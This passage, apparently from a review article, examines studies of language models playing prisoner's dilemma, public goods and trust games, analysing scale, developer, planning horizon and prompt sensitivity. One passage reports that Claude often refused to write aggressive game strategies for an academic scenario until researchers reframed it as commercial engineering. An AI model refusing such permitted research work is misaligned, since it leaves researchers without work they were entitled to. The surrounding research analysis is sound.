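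Such jumps may also exaggerate the differences between models, because each model played against itself. Suppose two models both copy the other player's last move and differ only in their first move. Against itself, the model that starts by cooperating would cooperate in every round, while the one that starts by defecting would never cooperate. A small change in training that affected only the first move could therefore raise the cooperation rate from 0% to 100%.

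The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 look more like a failure to follow the games than like selfishness, since it never cooperated in one game and gave everything away in the other. In Kumar and colleagues' six games, the 4- and 8-billion versions of Qwen3 chose a number near the maximum whether that was generous or greedy, and full contributions fit this pattern. Bin Tareaf also found that the 8-billion version accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points, even when it could have received 40 by rejecting them. If the small models were not responding to the payoffs, the larger Qwen3 models may contribute less because they understand the game better.

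A separate game provides some support for this. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Doing well requires guessing how far ahead the other player has thought. The Qwen3 models' choices came steadily closer to people's as model size increased. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the distance fell from 0.64 at 4 billion parameters to 0.06 at 32 billion. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was slightly further from people than the 7-billion version (0.22 against 0.17), so this pattern doesn't hold for both series either.

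Bin Tareaf's results for other models also suggest that the developer is not the main influence. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Mistral's 7-billion model, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 at similar sizes all cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Meta's 8-billion Llama 3.1 cooperated in 94% of rounds. Models from four developers therefore produced nearly the same result, even though two generations from one developer produced opposite results.

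Bin Tareaf is also the only author of this study, which covers at most four sizes in any Qwen series. Some of its results depend on the prompt, since listing the actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by at least 40 points for two of the models. Kumar and colleagues compared far more models and found a modest effect of size. Bin Tareaf's figures are therefore better evidence that training can outweigh size than that size has no effect.

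### Models that write whole strategies

Asking a model for one move at a time may reveal little about how well it can plan a policy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. One prompt described the game directly, another asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

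The researchers also simulated competition between the three attitudes. Each of twelve players has one attitude and plays everyone else, using a random strategy that matches that attitude. The simulation then copies one player, favoring those who earned more, and removes another at random. This repeats until all twelve share an attitude. If the attitudes did equally well, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

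With the direct prompt, when all three types of strategy started with four players each, aggressive strategies took over in 14% of simulations for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude. If the three types had been equally successful, the figure would have been 33%. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 66% of simulations for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude, compared with the 67% expected if all types were equally successful.

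The average payoffs explain this difference. In the population with eight aggressive players, an aggressive GPT-4o player earns 1.81 points a round against each of the seven others, 2.09 against each of two cooperative players and 2.26 against each of two neutral ones, a total of 21.4. A cooperative player earns only 1.55 against each of the eight aggressive players but about 3 against each of the other three, also a total of 21.4. Neither attitude has an advantage, so aggression wins about as often as expected from its starting share. For Claude, the same calculation gives 16.6 points for an aggressive player and 20.2 for a cooperative one.

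These simulations measure how far aggression spreads, rather than how often a model cooperates. Aggression spreads less with Claude because the aggressive strategies that Claude writes earn less, partly by provoking more defection. A model inclined to exploit others could get the same result if it was bad at doing so. Two other observations point more towards training. Both models' neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as their cooperative ones. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers sharing findings, until Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering. They suggest that training models to follow human values may have created a cooperative bias, but they did not test this.

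In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often aggression took over when eight of the twelve players started out aggressive.

| Model | Direct prompt | Disguised game | Rewritten after self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
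| GPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

With the newer models, aggressive strategies did not take over in a larger share of simulations than their starting share of the population in any of these cases. When populations started out balanced, aggressive strategies won in at most 27% of simulations. The two Claude models gave almost identical results with the direct prompt. This is evidence that a cooperative tendency in written strategies can persist from one model generation to the next.

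Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the developer correlates most strongly with the outcome. The results don't support this well. In balanced populations with the direct prompt, aggression won in 14% of simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2% with each of the other three models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore clearly differs from the rest, which include Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also mattered at least as much as the model. Averaged over the four newer models in the table, aggression took over in 24% of simulations with the direct prompt and 51% with each of the other prompts, while the averages for the four models ranged from 32% to 53%.

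Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges the gap between the two Google models and warns against treating the developer as a cause. One reason is that each developer's own model turned its strategies into code, so a difference in programming could look like a difference in strategy. The same problem weakens the comparison between generations, because GPT-4o coded the strategies for both older models. GPT-5.4 Mini is also a questionable successor to GPT-4o because it comes from a cheaper tier.

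Other comparisons of developers disagree. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive, while Vallinder and Hughes, using older models and a different game, ranked Claude first for cooperation, Gemini second and GPT last. If the ranking depends on the release and the game, knowing the developer doesn't help much in predicting how its next model will behave.

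### Which part of training?

None of these experiments changes a model's training while keeping everything else the same. Affonso nevertheless proposes that the Claude models' high rates come from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. As evidence, Affonso compared the reasons the models gave for their choices. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, versus 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano.

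The Claude models also resembled one another in their wording generally. Across all developers, models from different developers differed, on average, 1.33 times as much as models from the same developer. Without Anthropic, the ratio fell to 1.0, which means that models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different ones. Only Anthropic's training seems to produce a consistent house style.

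But models with a shared style can behave differently. Haiku's wording resembled that of the other Claude models, yet it cooperated much less, even after allowing for its opponents. The Claude models' apparent preference for cooperation also did not carry over to every game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games, which mostly lasted ten rounds, but consistently defected in the single-round dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues.

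The way researchers ask for a decision can matter as much as any of this. In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of its decisions, and in 54% of those made after the opponent cooperated. The neutral strategies it wrote for Zúñiga Bolívar almost always cooperated with each other. These results are compatible because Zúñiga Bolívar's matches were a hundred times longer and the opponents were friendlier. The same model, with no change in size or training, can therefore look like a defector in one experiment and a reliable cooperator in another.

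## Whether planning further ahead leads to cooperation

Planning could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly defected in short games but wrote cooperative strategies for much longer ones. A player that looks ahead has more to lose by defecting when many rounds remain. If larger models plan better, they might cooperate more in long games and less near a known end. Studies of different games would then reach opposite conclusions about scale.

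To plan in a repeated game, a player has to predict how its partner will respond, take account of the rounds still to come, and choose a move that fits both. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 correctly predicted the moves of a partner that alternated between the two options, but it didn't use the predictions until Akata and colleagues made it state them before choosing. A cooperation rate alone isn't enough to tell which ability a model lacks.

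### What a planner would do in ten rounds

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten announced rounds, and an opponent that plays grim trigger. A player who first defects in round k earns 3 points in each of the k − 1 rounds before it, 5 in round k, and 1 in each of the 10 − k rounds that remain:

3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 12 + 2k.

| Plan against grim trigger | Points |
|---|---|
| Defect from round 1 | 14 |
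| Defect from round 5 | 22 |
| Defect from round 9 | 30 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 |
| Cooperate throughout | 30 |

Each round that a player delays defecting adds 2 points, so the best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect. Finding this plan requires looking only one round ahead. A player who considers only the current round defects at once, because defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. A player who also considers the next round waits, because defecting now earns 5 + 1 = 6 points over the two rounds, while defecting in the next round earns 3 + 5 = 8. The same is true in every round until the tenth, when there is no next round to wait for.

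Looking even further ahead can undo this cooperation if the opponent is a planner too, because backward induction from a known final round leads to defection from round 1. Constant defection in such a game can therefore come from a player who never looks past the current round or from one who reasons all the way back from the last.

When the end of the game is uncertain, a player that plans ahead should cooperate steadily with a grim-trigger player if the chance of another round is above 0.5, and defect immediately if it is below. A model that plans should therefore change its behaviour when the horizon changes. It should also adapt to its partner. Against a player that always cooperates, the best plan for ten rounds is to defect every time, which earns 50 points.

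### The reputation argument

Backward induction assumes that each player is certain the other is selfish and reasons in the same way. Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 how a little doubt about this can make early cooperation worthwhile.

Suppose a player thinks the opponent plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. The player could defect throughout, or it could test the opponent by cooperating in round 1, continuing only while the opponent cooperates, and defecting in round 10 regardless.

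| Plan | Points against grim trigger | Points against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Test the opponent | 32 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

The test gains 18 points if the opponent plays grim trigger and loses 1 if it doesn't. If q is the probability that the opponent plays grim trigger, the test is worth making when 18q > 1 − q, or when q is above 1/19 (about 5%). In a two-round game, the gain is only 2 points, so q would have to exceed one third. The longer the game, the lower q can be for cooperation to be worth trying.

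Now suppose the opponent is another selfish player who knows about this doubt, rather than a committed defector. If it defects in round 1, it reveals that it isn't playing grim trigger and earns little from then on. If it cooperates, it might still be playing grim trigger as far as the other player knows, and both go on earning 3 points a round. A selfish player therefore has a reason to build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it near the end. This argument predicts that two good planners will cooperate early and defect late.

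### The last round in Affonso's games

Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes one model that behaves much like this. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round 9, then never cooperated in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero in the last round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% in every round. These figures, too, pool several kinds of cooperation game.

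Gemini 3 Pro's collapse in cooperation is hard to explain as a reaction to its opponents. Over all rounds, it cooperated 77.5% of the time when the opponent had just cooperated, so something other than the previous move must have changed its response. The obvious candidate is the number of rounds, which was in the prompt. The model's written reasoning also changed in round 10, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

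Affonso likens this pattern to the reputation argument and concludes that the Gemini models have learned the logic of finite repetition. The final defection is weak evidence for that, since a model can choose it by comparing payoffs within one round. The earlier cooperation is stronger evidence, because a model that compared payoffs one round at a time would have defected from the start. But a simple rule, such as "copy the opponent, then defect in the last round", would produce the same moves, and a model could have learned it from texts about the game. Testing Gemini against partners that start defecting in round 8 or 9 would show whether it can move its own defection earlier when that would increase its payoff.

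Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not apply backward induction. A simpler explanation is that Opus may have copied its opponents' previous moves to the end, without treating the last round differently. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. If it responded the same way in round 10, its 57% cooperation rate in that round would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. That is plausible, since the fixed strategies it met included a constant defector and a random player.

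Cooperating in the last round also doesn't prove that a model can't plan. A model could see that defecting would score higher and still choose to cooperate. Against grim trigger, that choice loses 2 points out of 32, and the example prompt that Affonso prints gives the payoffs without telling the model to maximise its score.

GPT-5 Nano is the hardest of the three to interpret, because full backward induction and no foresight both lead to constant defection. The explanation Affonso quotes from it is based on the dominant strategy, which is a property of a single round. Some of its opponents were programs that would have kept cooperating until it defected. A planner that recognised them would have cooperated with them for most of the game, so short-sighted play seems the better explanation.

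### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Changing the horizon is a more direct test of planning. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In six of them, one OpenAI model and one Google model played against each other and against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The prompt included this probability, the history of the match and an instruction to maximise the model's total score. The model had to write a short reason before each move.

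The table compares cooperation rates in the main tournaments with the choice a player who plans ahead would make against grim trigger. The expected points don't account for the 30-round limit, which few matches reached.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected points: always cooperate / always defect | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
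| 10% | 30 / 14 | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 / 8 | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 / 5.3 | – | 2% | – | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated when the expected gains from future rounds made cooperation worthwhile, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, even though such short matches give little reason to cooperate.

Each tournament had five phases, and after each one the strategies with higher average scores received more of the 24 places. When games had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from two places to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase. When the chance was 10%, Gemini kept its two places and GPT-4o mini grew from two to three. In long games, a fixed habit of cooperating can do as well as planning ahead, so a high cooperation rate in those games is poor evidence of planning.

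Gemini 2.5 Flash also planned badly against some partners. When the match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated in only 70% of rounds against grim trigger. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have broken the cooperation itself. Defecting first cuts the expected points for the rest of the match from 30 to 14. The loss is about the same in round 8 as in round 1, because the expected number of remaining rounds stays about the same. A first defection can reveal whether a partner retaliates, which is useful against an opponent that doesn't, but grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so Gemini could not use what it learned.

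These results provide little evidence about scale. Both newer models cooperated more than their predecessors, but neither responded more when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%. Cooperation fell by 16 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 1 for each OpenAI model. The older models didn't play in the 75% tournament, where the difference between Google's and OpenAI's newer models was greatest. All four models came from cheap tiers, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

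### What the models wrote about the horizon

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 written reasons and had two other language models classify about a tenth of them, looking for any mention of the horizon. A mention could be explicit, such as the ending probability, or implicit, such as "in the long run". In one of their tables, Google's models mention the horizon in 95% of reasons and OpenAI's in 76%. The counts in another table give 70% and 58%. The percentages differ between the tables, but Google's models mention the horizon more often in both.

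The gap was widest when matches were shortest. With a 75% chance of the game ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 sampled reasons, and GPT-4o mini did so in three of ten. Ten reasons are too few for a reliable rate, but one of them shows that a model can mention the horizon and still give it almost no weight. GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game continued.

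A Gemini model made a different mistake in one match, where it considered the future but misjudged its opponent. The match had a 25% chance of ending after each round, and the model defected, writing that it should prioritise short-term points. At that probability, cooperating with a player that reciprocates earns more. The opponent was using a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and defects only after the other player has. Gemini described it as having defected twice and cooperated once, and took the defections as a sign of hostility, although Gemini had provoked both.

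When the game had a 25% chance of ending, Google's models cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled decisions where they mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where they didn't. With a 10% chance, the two rates were nearly equal. OpenAI's models cooperated slightly more when they mentioned the horizon, at both probabilities. These figures seem to combine each company's older and newer model, so some of the difference could come from one model both defecting more and mentioning the horizon more.

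Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drives the models' decisions. The written reasons alone can't establish that, since a model may produce a reason to suit a move it was going to make anyway. The change in ending probability is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled it and Gemini 2.5 Flash's behaviour changed with it, whatever the model wrote.

### Fixed and changing partners

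Changing partners every round also removes a player's future with any one partner, even though the game continues. Nobody can reward or punish what a player did before, so each round is effectively a single game. In experiments that Montero-Porras and colleagues published in 2022, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison between fixed and changing partners with five small open models over 100 rounds. They used the payoffs of the human experiment (4, 3, 1 and 0) and called the options blue and yellow. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, the largest drop of any model. Falcon stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-mini cooperated more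 with changing partners than with a fixed one, and Phi-mini's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

Phi-mini's result fits worst with the idea that these models plan, because its behavior changed in the opposite direction from what planning would predict. Qwen2.5 may not have responded to anything. In the changing-partner condition, its opponent was an agent without memory, which couldn't retaliate and cooperated every time. Defecting throughout would have earned Qwen2.5 400 points instead of 300. The printed prompt also lists blue, the cooperative option, first, so a model that always picks the first option would look perfectly cooperative.

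The model was given the history of the game when its partner was fixed, but no history of individual opponents when its partners changed. Some of Phi-mini's increase may therefore come from no longer having a record of earlier defections. Gao and Raffo also appear to have run each condition once, and they told the models to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy. That instruction suits a study of whether models imitate people, but it makes the results less useful for measuring how well models plan.

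### Claims about long games

None of the GPT-4 experiments measured whether it plans better over long games than other models do, though its high scores might suggest that it does. Akata and colleagues scored it over ten rounds, Lorè and Heydari's games had a single round, and the 100-round experiment by Fontana and colleagues did not include GPT-4.

The opposite claim has no better support. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, state that larger models reason better about other players in repeated games but do worse at planning over long horizons. They give no figures and cite two papers. One, by Fan and three co-authors from 2023, predates the first reasoning models. The other is the study by Willis and colleagues. Its models did all their planning before the matches began and their sizes are unpublished, so the results can't show that larger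 models do worse as the horizon grows.

Tonini and Galke tested three models with about 14 billion parameters each, so their experiment doesn't compare sizes. Every five rounds, the model wrote a long-term plan, criticised it and revised it. In tournaments where each player aimed for the highest personal score, Qwen3 cooperated in 22% of rounds, Phi-4 in 21% and Cogito in 50%. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules, the state of the game and the opponent's behaviour, but three models are too few to establish a link between poor understanding and cooperation.

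The goal in the prompt may have mattered more than the planning. A player aiming for the highest score in the tournament has to beat the others, but mutual cooperation gives both players the same points. When Tonini and Galke divided the players into teams, let them play both teammates and rivals, and asked for high group scores as well as personal ones, Phi-4's cooperation rate doubled to 43% and Qwen3's rose to 32%. The models wrote plans in both versions, though for different goals, so we can't tell what planning itself contributed without a version that leaves it out.

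*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) could have tested planning over longer games. In the study, language models played against 240 established strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games lasted either a known 50 rounds or an uncertain number, with a 5% chance of ending after each round. Comparing the two versions would show whether the models defected near a known end, but the paper doesn't report their results separately or name the models.

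The models reportedly performed as well as the best classical strategies or better. They usually settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and moved towards defection against hostile ones. This is reciprocity, which a player can achieve by looking only at past moves.

Singh and colleagues also changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of some games and compared the models with ten people. They write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in the results they report that the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4. They also report that, against opponents with a fixed strategy, the model cooperated 81.4% of the time and averaged 4.25 points. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points. Unless the two reported figures cover different rounds, at least one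 of them is wrong, so the comparison with people is weak evidence.

### Two sizes of GPT-OSS over hundreds of rounds

*The Memory Curse* offers better evidence on the effect of size over long horizons because it includes two versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and asked for high long-term rewards, so a model that planned ahead had strong reason to cooperate. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the models could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

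The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player hands over money that the other may keep. These are the cooperation rates when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Game | Parameters | No visible history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 billion | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
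| Prisoner's dilemma | 120 billion | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | 20 billion | 4.2% | 43.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| Public goods | 120 billion | 0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 billion | 20.5% | 42.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 120 billion | 2.1% | 92.8% | 100% | 12.6% |
| Trust game | 20 billion | 2.9% | 28.7% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Trust game | 120 billion | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |

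The first two columns of results are the best sign in these experiments that a larger model takes more account of the future. When nobody can see earlier rounds, a partner can't reward cooperation or punish defection. Under this condition, both models mostly defected, and the larger one cooperated less than the smaller in three of the four games. When two rounds were visible, which makes reciprocity possible, the larger model's cooperation rose by 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the game, and the smaller one's by 22 to 45.

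That advantage largely disappeared when the models could see 80 rounds of history. The larger model still cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the other three games it did little better than the smaller one, or slightly worse. Some of its results varied widely between runs. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, it averaged 34% cooperation with a standard deviation of 47 points, which suggests that one run settled into cooperation and the others into defection.

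Across the seven models in the study, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Size doesn't predict whether a model's cooperation declined. In the trust game, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder still cooperated 98% of the time with 80 rounds visible, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had fallen to 7%. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder cooperated 8% of the time and Llama 3.3 100%.

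The decline seems to come from the record of past defections rather than the length of the prompt. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered in all five models they tested. A model that has seen dozens of defections may be right to predict another, but it fails to account for how much it could gain by trying to restore cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 99% chance of another round, a model that cooperates once after a long run of mutual defection loses 1 point if the attempt fails and gains about 197 if it restores lasting cooperation. The attempt is therefore worth making even with a 1% chance of success.

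Writing out reasons often made the problem worse. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated every time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. The researchers picked this case as the one where reasoning hurt Llama most, and reasoning made almost no difference to its choices in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that a model reasoning about a long history spends much of its answer listing old defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. If so, more reasoning can lead a model to focus on past rounds instead of future ones.

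The researchers then tried to make Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model look ahead by training it on reasoning about long-term benefits, which they had selected from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose in three games outside the training, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma.

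The researchers chose the training examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral's model could have learned to plan, or to cooperate and give long-term reasons for it. Researchers could tell which by testing the model in a game with a known last round or a low chance of continuing, where a planner should defect. The published comparison keeps the chance of another round at 99% throughout.

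## How far the measurements can be trusted

A cooperation rate depends on the prompt the researchers choose as well as on the model, though every comparison so far treats it as a property of the model. If rewording a game changes cooperation more than switching to a larger model does, a difference between two sizes may hold for only one wording. Kumar and colleagues' estimate implies that going from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters moves results about 12% of the way from selfish play to the best joint outcome, so even a fairly small effect of wording could hide the effect of size.

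### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf changed one feature of each game's setup at a time. Some changes affected only the prompt's form, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order or presenting the history as a narrative instead of a table. Others affected its content, such as a request to reason step by step, a selfish or generous persona, a shorter memory, or labels that described the actions as acting fairly and exploiting. Each model usually played a changed version ten times, compared with 30 for the original.

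Changes in content shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in form did so in 8 of 71. These counts combine results from the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and a game in which agents try to agree on a name, and include only shifts that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some changes of each kind had very large effects in the prisoner's dilemma.

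| Change | Model | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the opposite order | Qwen3, 14 billion | 85% | 27% |
| Actions in the opposite order | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 94% | 54% |
| Request to reason step by step | Qwen3, 8 billion | 100% | 1% |
| Self-interested persona | Qwen3, 8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Self-interested persona | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% | 0% |

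The persona results are reasonable, since defecting serves a self-interested player. The order of the actions gives a model no reason to change its choice, so the 58-point drop for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 is a measurement problem. The request to reason is harder to classify. It adds no information about the game, and many researchers would consider it neutral, yet it nearly eliminated cooperation in the 8-billion-parameter version. Li and Shirado saw a similar drop when they made GPT-4o reason before choosing.

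### How a prompt could reverse a ranking

With the original prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 cooperated 100% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter version 85%, so the smaller model looks more cooperative. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model's rate fell to 1%. The larger model would then rank higher unless the same request cut its rate to 1% or less. Two researchers could therefore test the same models and reach opposite conclusions about size because only one asked for reasoning.

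Changing the prompt can also create a difference between model sizes. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both cooperated in every round with the original prompt. When the prompt's content was changed, the larger model's cooperation rate never fell below 91%, while the smaller model's fell to 32% under at least one change.

Giving both sizes the same prompt makes the comparison fair, but the result may apply only to that prompt, because the same wording can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

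### The same game in different units

A change in the size of the payoffs is an even stricter test, because game theory predicts exactly what should happen. If a researcher multiplies all four payoffs by the same positive number λ, the better choice stays the same in every situation. The condition for two grim-trigger players to sustain cooperation does not change either, because λ cancels:

(λT − λR) / (λT − λP) = (T − R) / (T − P).

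The game must continue with a probability of at least 0.5 whether the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 or 500, 300, 100 and 0.

Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether language models behave this way. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, with payoffs described as penalties. The penalty was 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. The researchers multiplied these numbers by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran each factor in five languages, with every pairing of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas, and repeated each combination ten times.

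The main results cover five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 without reasoning, and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. Together they played 10,000 games and made 200,000 decisions.

All five models' cooperation rates changed with the units. Grok's changed the most, averaging 27% at one factor and 91% at another. Most of the change occurred at factors of 1 or below. Its direction differed between models, and the effects also varied between languages. Averaging across models makes the effect look smaller, because increases in some models cancel decreases in others.

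Ten averages will always differ somewhat by chance, so Huynh and colleagues shuffled the factor labels thousands of times to see how large a range chance would produce. The result was weakest for Claude Haiku 4.5, but even for that model, a range as large as the real one appeared in only about 2 of every 1,000 shuffles.

In an earlier version of the study, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and concluded that larger payoffs make models more cooperative. The share of GPT-4o's games that resembled constant defection fell from about 49% to 21%, while Mistral Large hardly changed. With ten factors and newer models, the combined results still showed less constant defection at higher payoffs, but it became more common in some models and less common in others.

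The researchers offer several possible explanations, but the experiment can't be used to distinguish between them. Numbers below 1 are rare as payoffs in training text, and models break them into tokens differently. The story and persona stay the same as the payoffs shrink, so they may have more influence. How a developer trained the model may also matter, or the model may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to higher stakes.

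Models' sensitivity to payoff units makes it harder to compare studies of scale. Li and Shirado gave their players 100 points to keep or give away, while many other researchers used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The games also differ in other ways, but the units alone could account for part of the disagreement. Huynh and colleagues did not compare sizes within one model family, so it isn't known whether larger models are less sensitive to units.

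### Sorting moves into strategies

Besides measuring how often the models cooperated, Huynh and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four known strategies: always cooperate; always defect; tit-for-tat; and win-stay, lose-shift. The last of these repeats the player's previous move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

Their method first looks for strategies that would have produced exactly the same moves against the same opponent. If only one fits, the method assigns that label. If several fit, a small neural network ranks them, and if none fits, the network picks a label on its own. The researchers trained the network on simulated games between players with known strategies and random opponents. It identified the correct strategy in 98.5% of similar games not used in training. Accuracy fell to 81% when the simulated players made random errors in 20% of their moves,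 and some of the language models departed from the nearest strategy almost that often.

Even a perfect classifier could not always identify a single strategy from a player's moves. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, each player's moves fit three of the four strategies. The labels therefore describe the moves in a game but don't establish which rule a model followed.

Comparing successive moves directly avoids some of this ambiguity. Huynh and colleagues measured how much a model's next choice depended on its own last move and how much on its partner's. Its own move mattered more in all five models, though only slightly for Claude. Four models also tended to return their partner's cooperation, but Qwen3 tended to do the opposite. If models mostly repeat themselves, a wording that changes only the first move can change the cooperation rate for the whole game.

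### Language, personas and a possible misreading

Huynh and colleagues took their prompts from a program for running such experiments. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presented the program and reported tests of four models. The models were Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), Mistral Large (123 billion), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4. They made 72,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in the same five languages: English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese.

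Personas had roughly the expected effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of selfish agents received high penalties with little variation, and selfish agents exploited cooperative ones. Penalties were generally lower in English, which indicates more cooperation, and stayed high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large.

Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages, while Llama 3.1 changed little. Llama is the larger of the two models with published sizes, but a comparison of two models from different developers can't establish that size makes a model less sensitive to language.

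Part of the apparent language effect may come from a mistake in the prompts. Huynh and colleagues found that the published Arabic and Chinese versions describe the payoffs as penalties but ask the model to maximise its reward. They kept the wording to match the original experiment, and they warn against attributing differences between languages to language alone. Their comparison across payoff scales is safer because the wording within each language stayed the same.

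In the same study, when every number in the payoff table was 1 or less, several models cooperated more if the prompt gave them a selfish persona than if it gave them a cooperative one. Qwen3 and Grok showed this reversal at every factor.

One possible reason is that some models read the penalties as rewards. These are the numbers for one player at a factor of 1:

| This player's choice | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
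|---|---|---|
| A (defect) | 6 | 0 |
| B (cooperate) | 10 | 2 |

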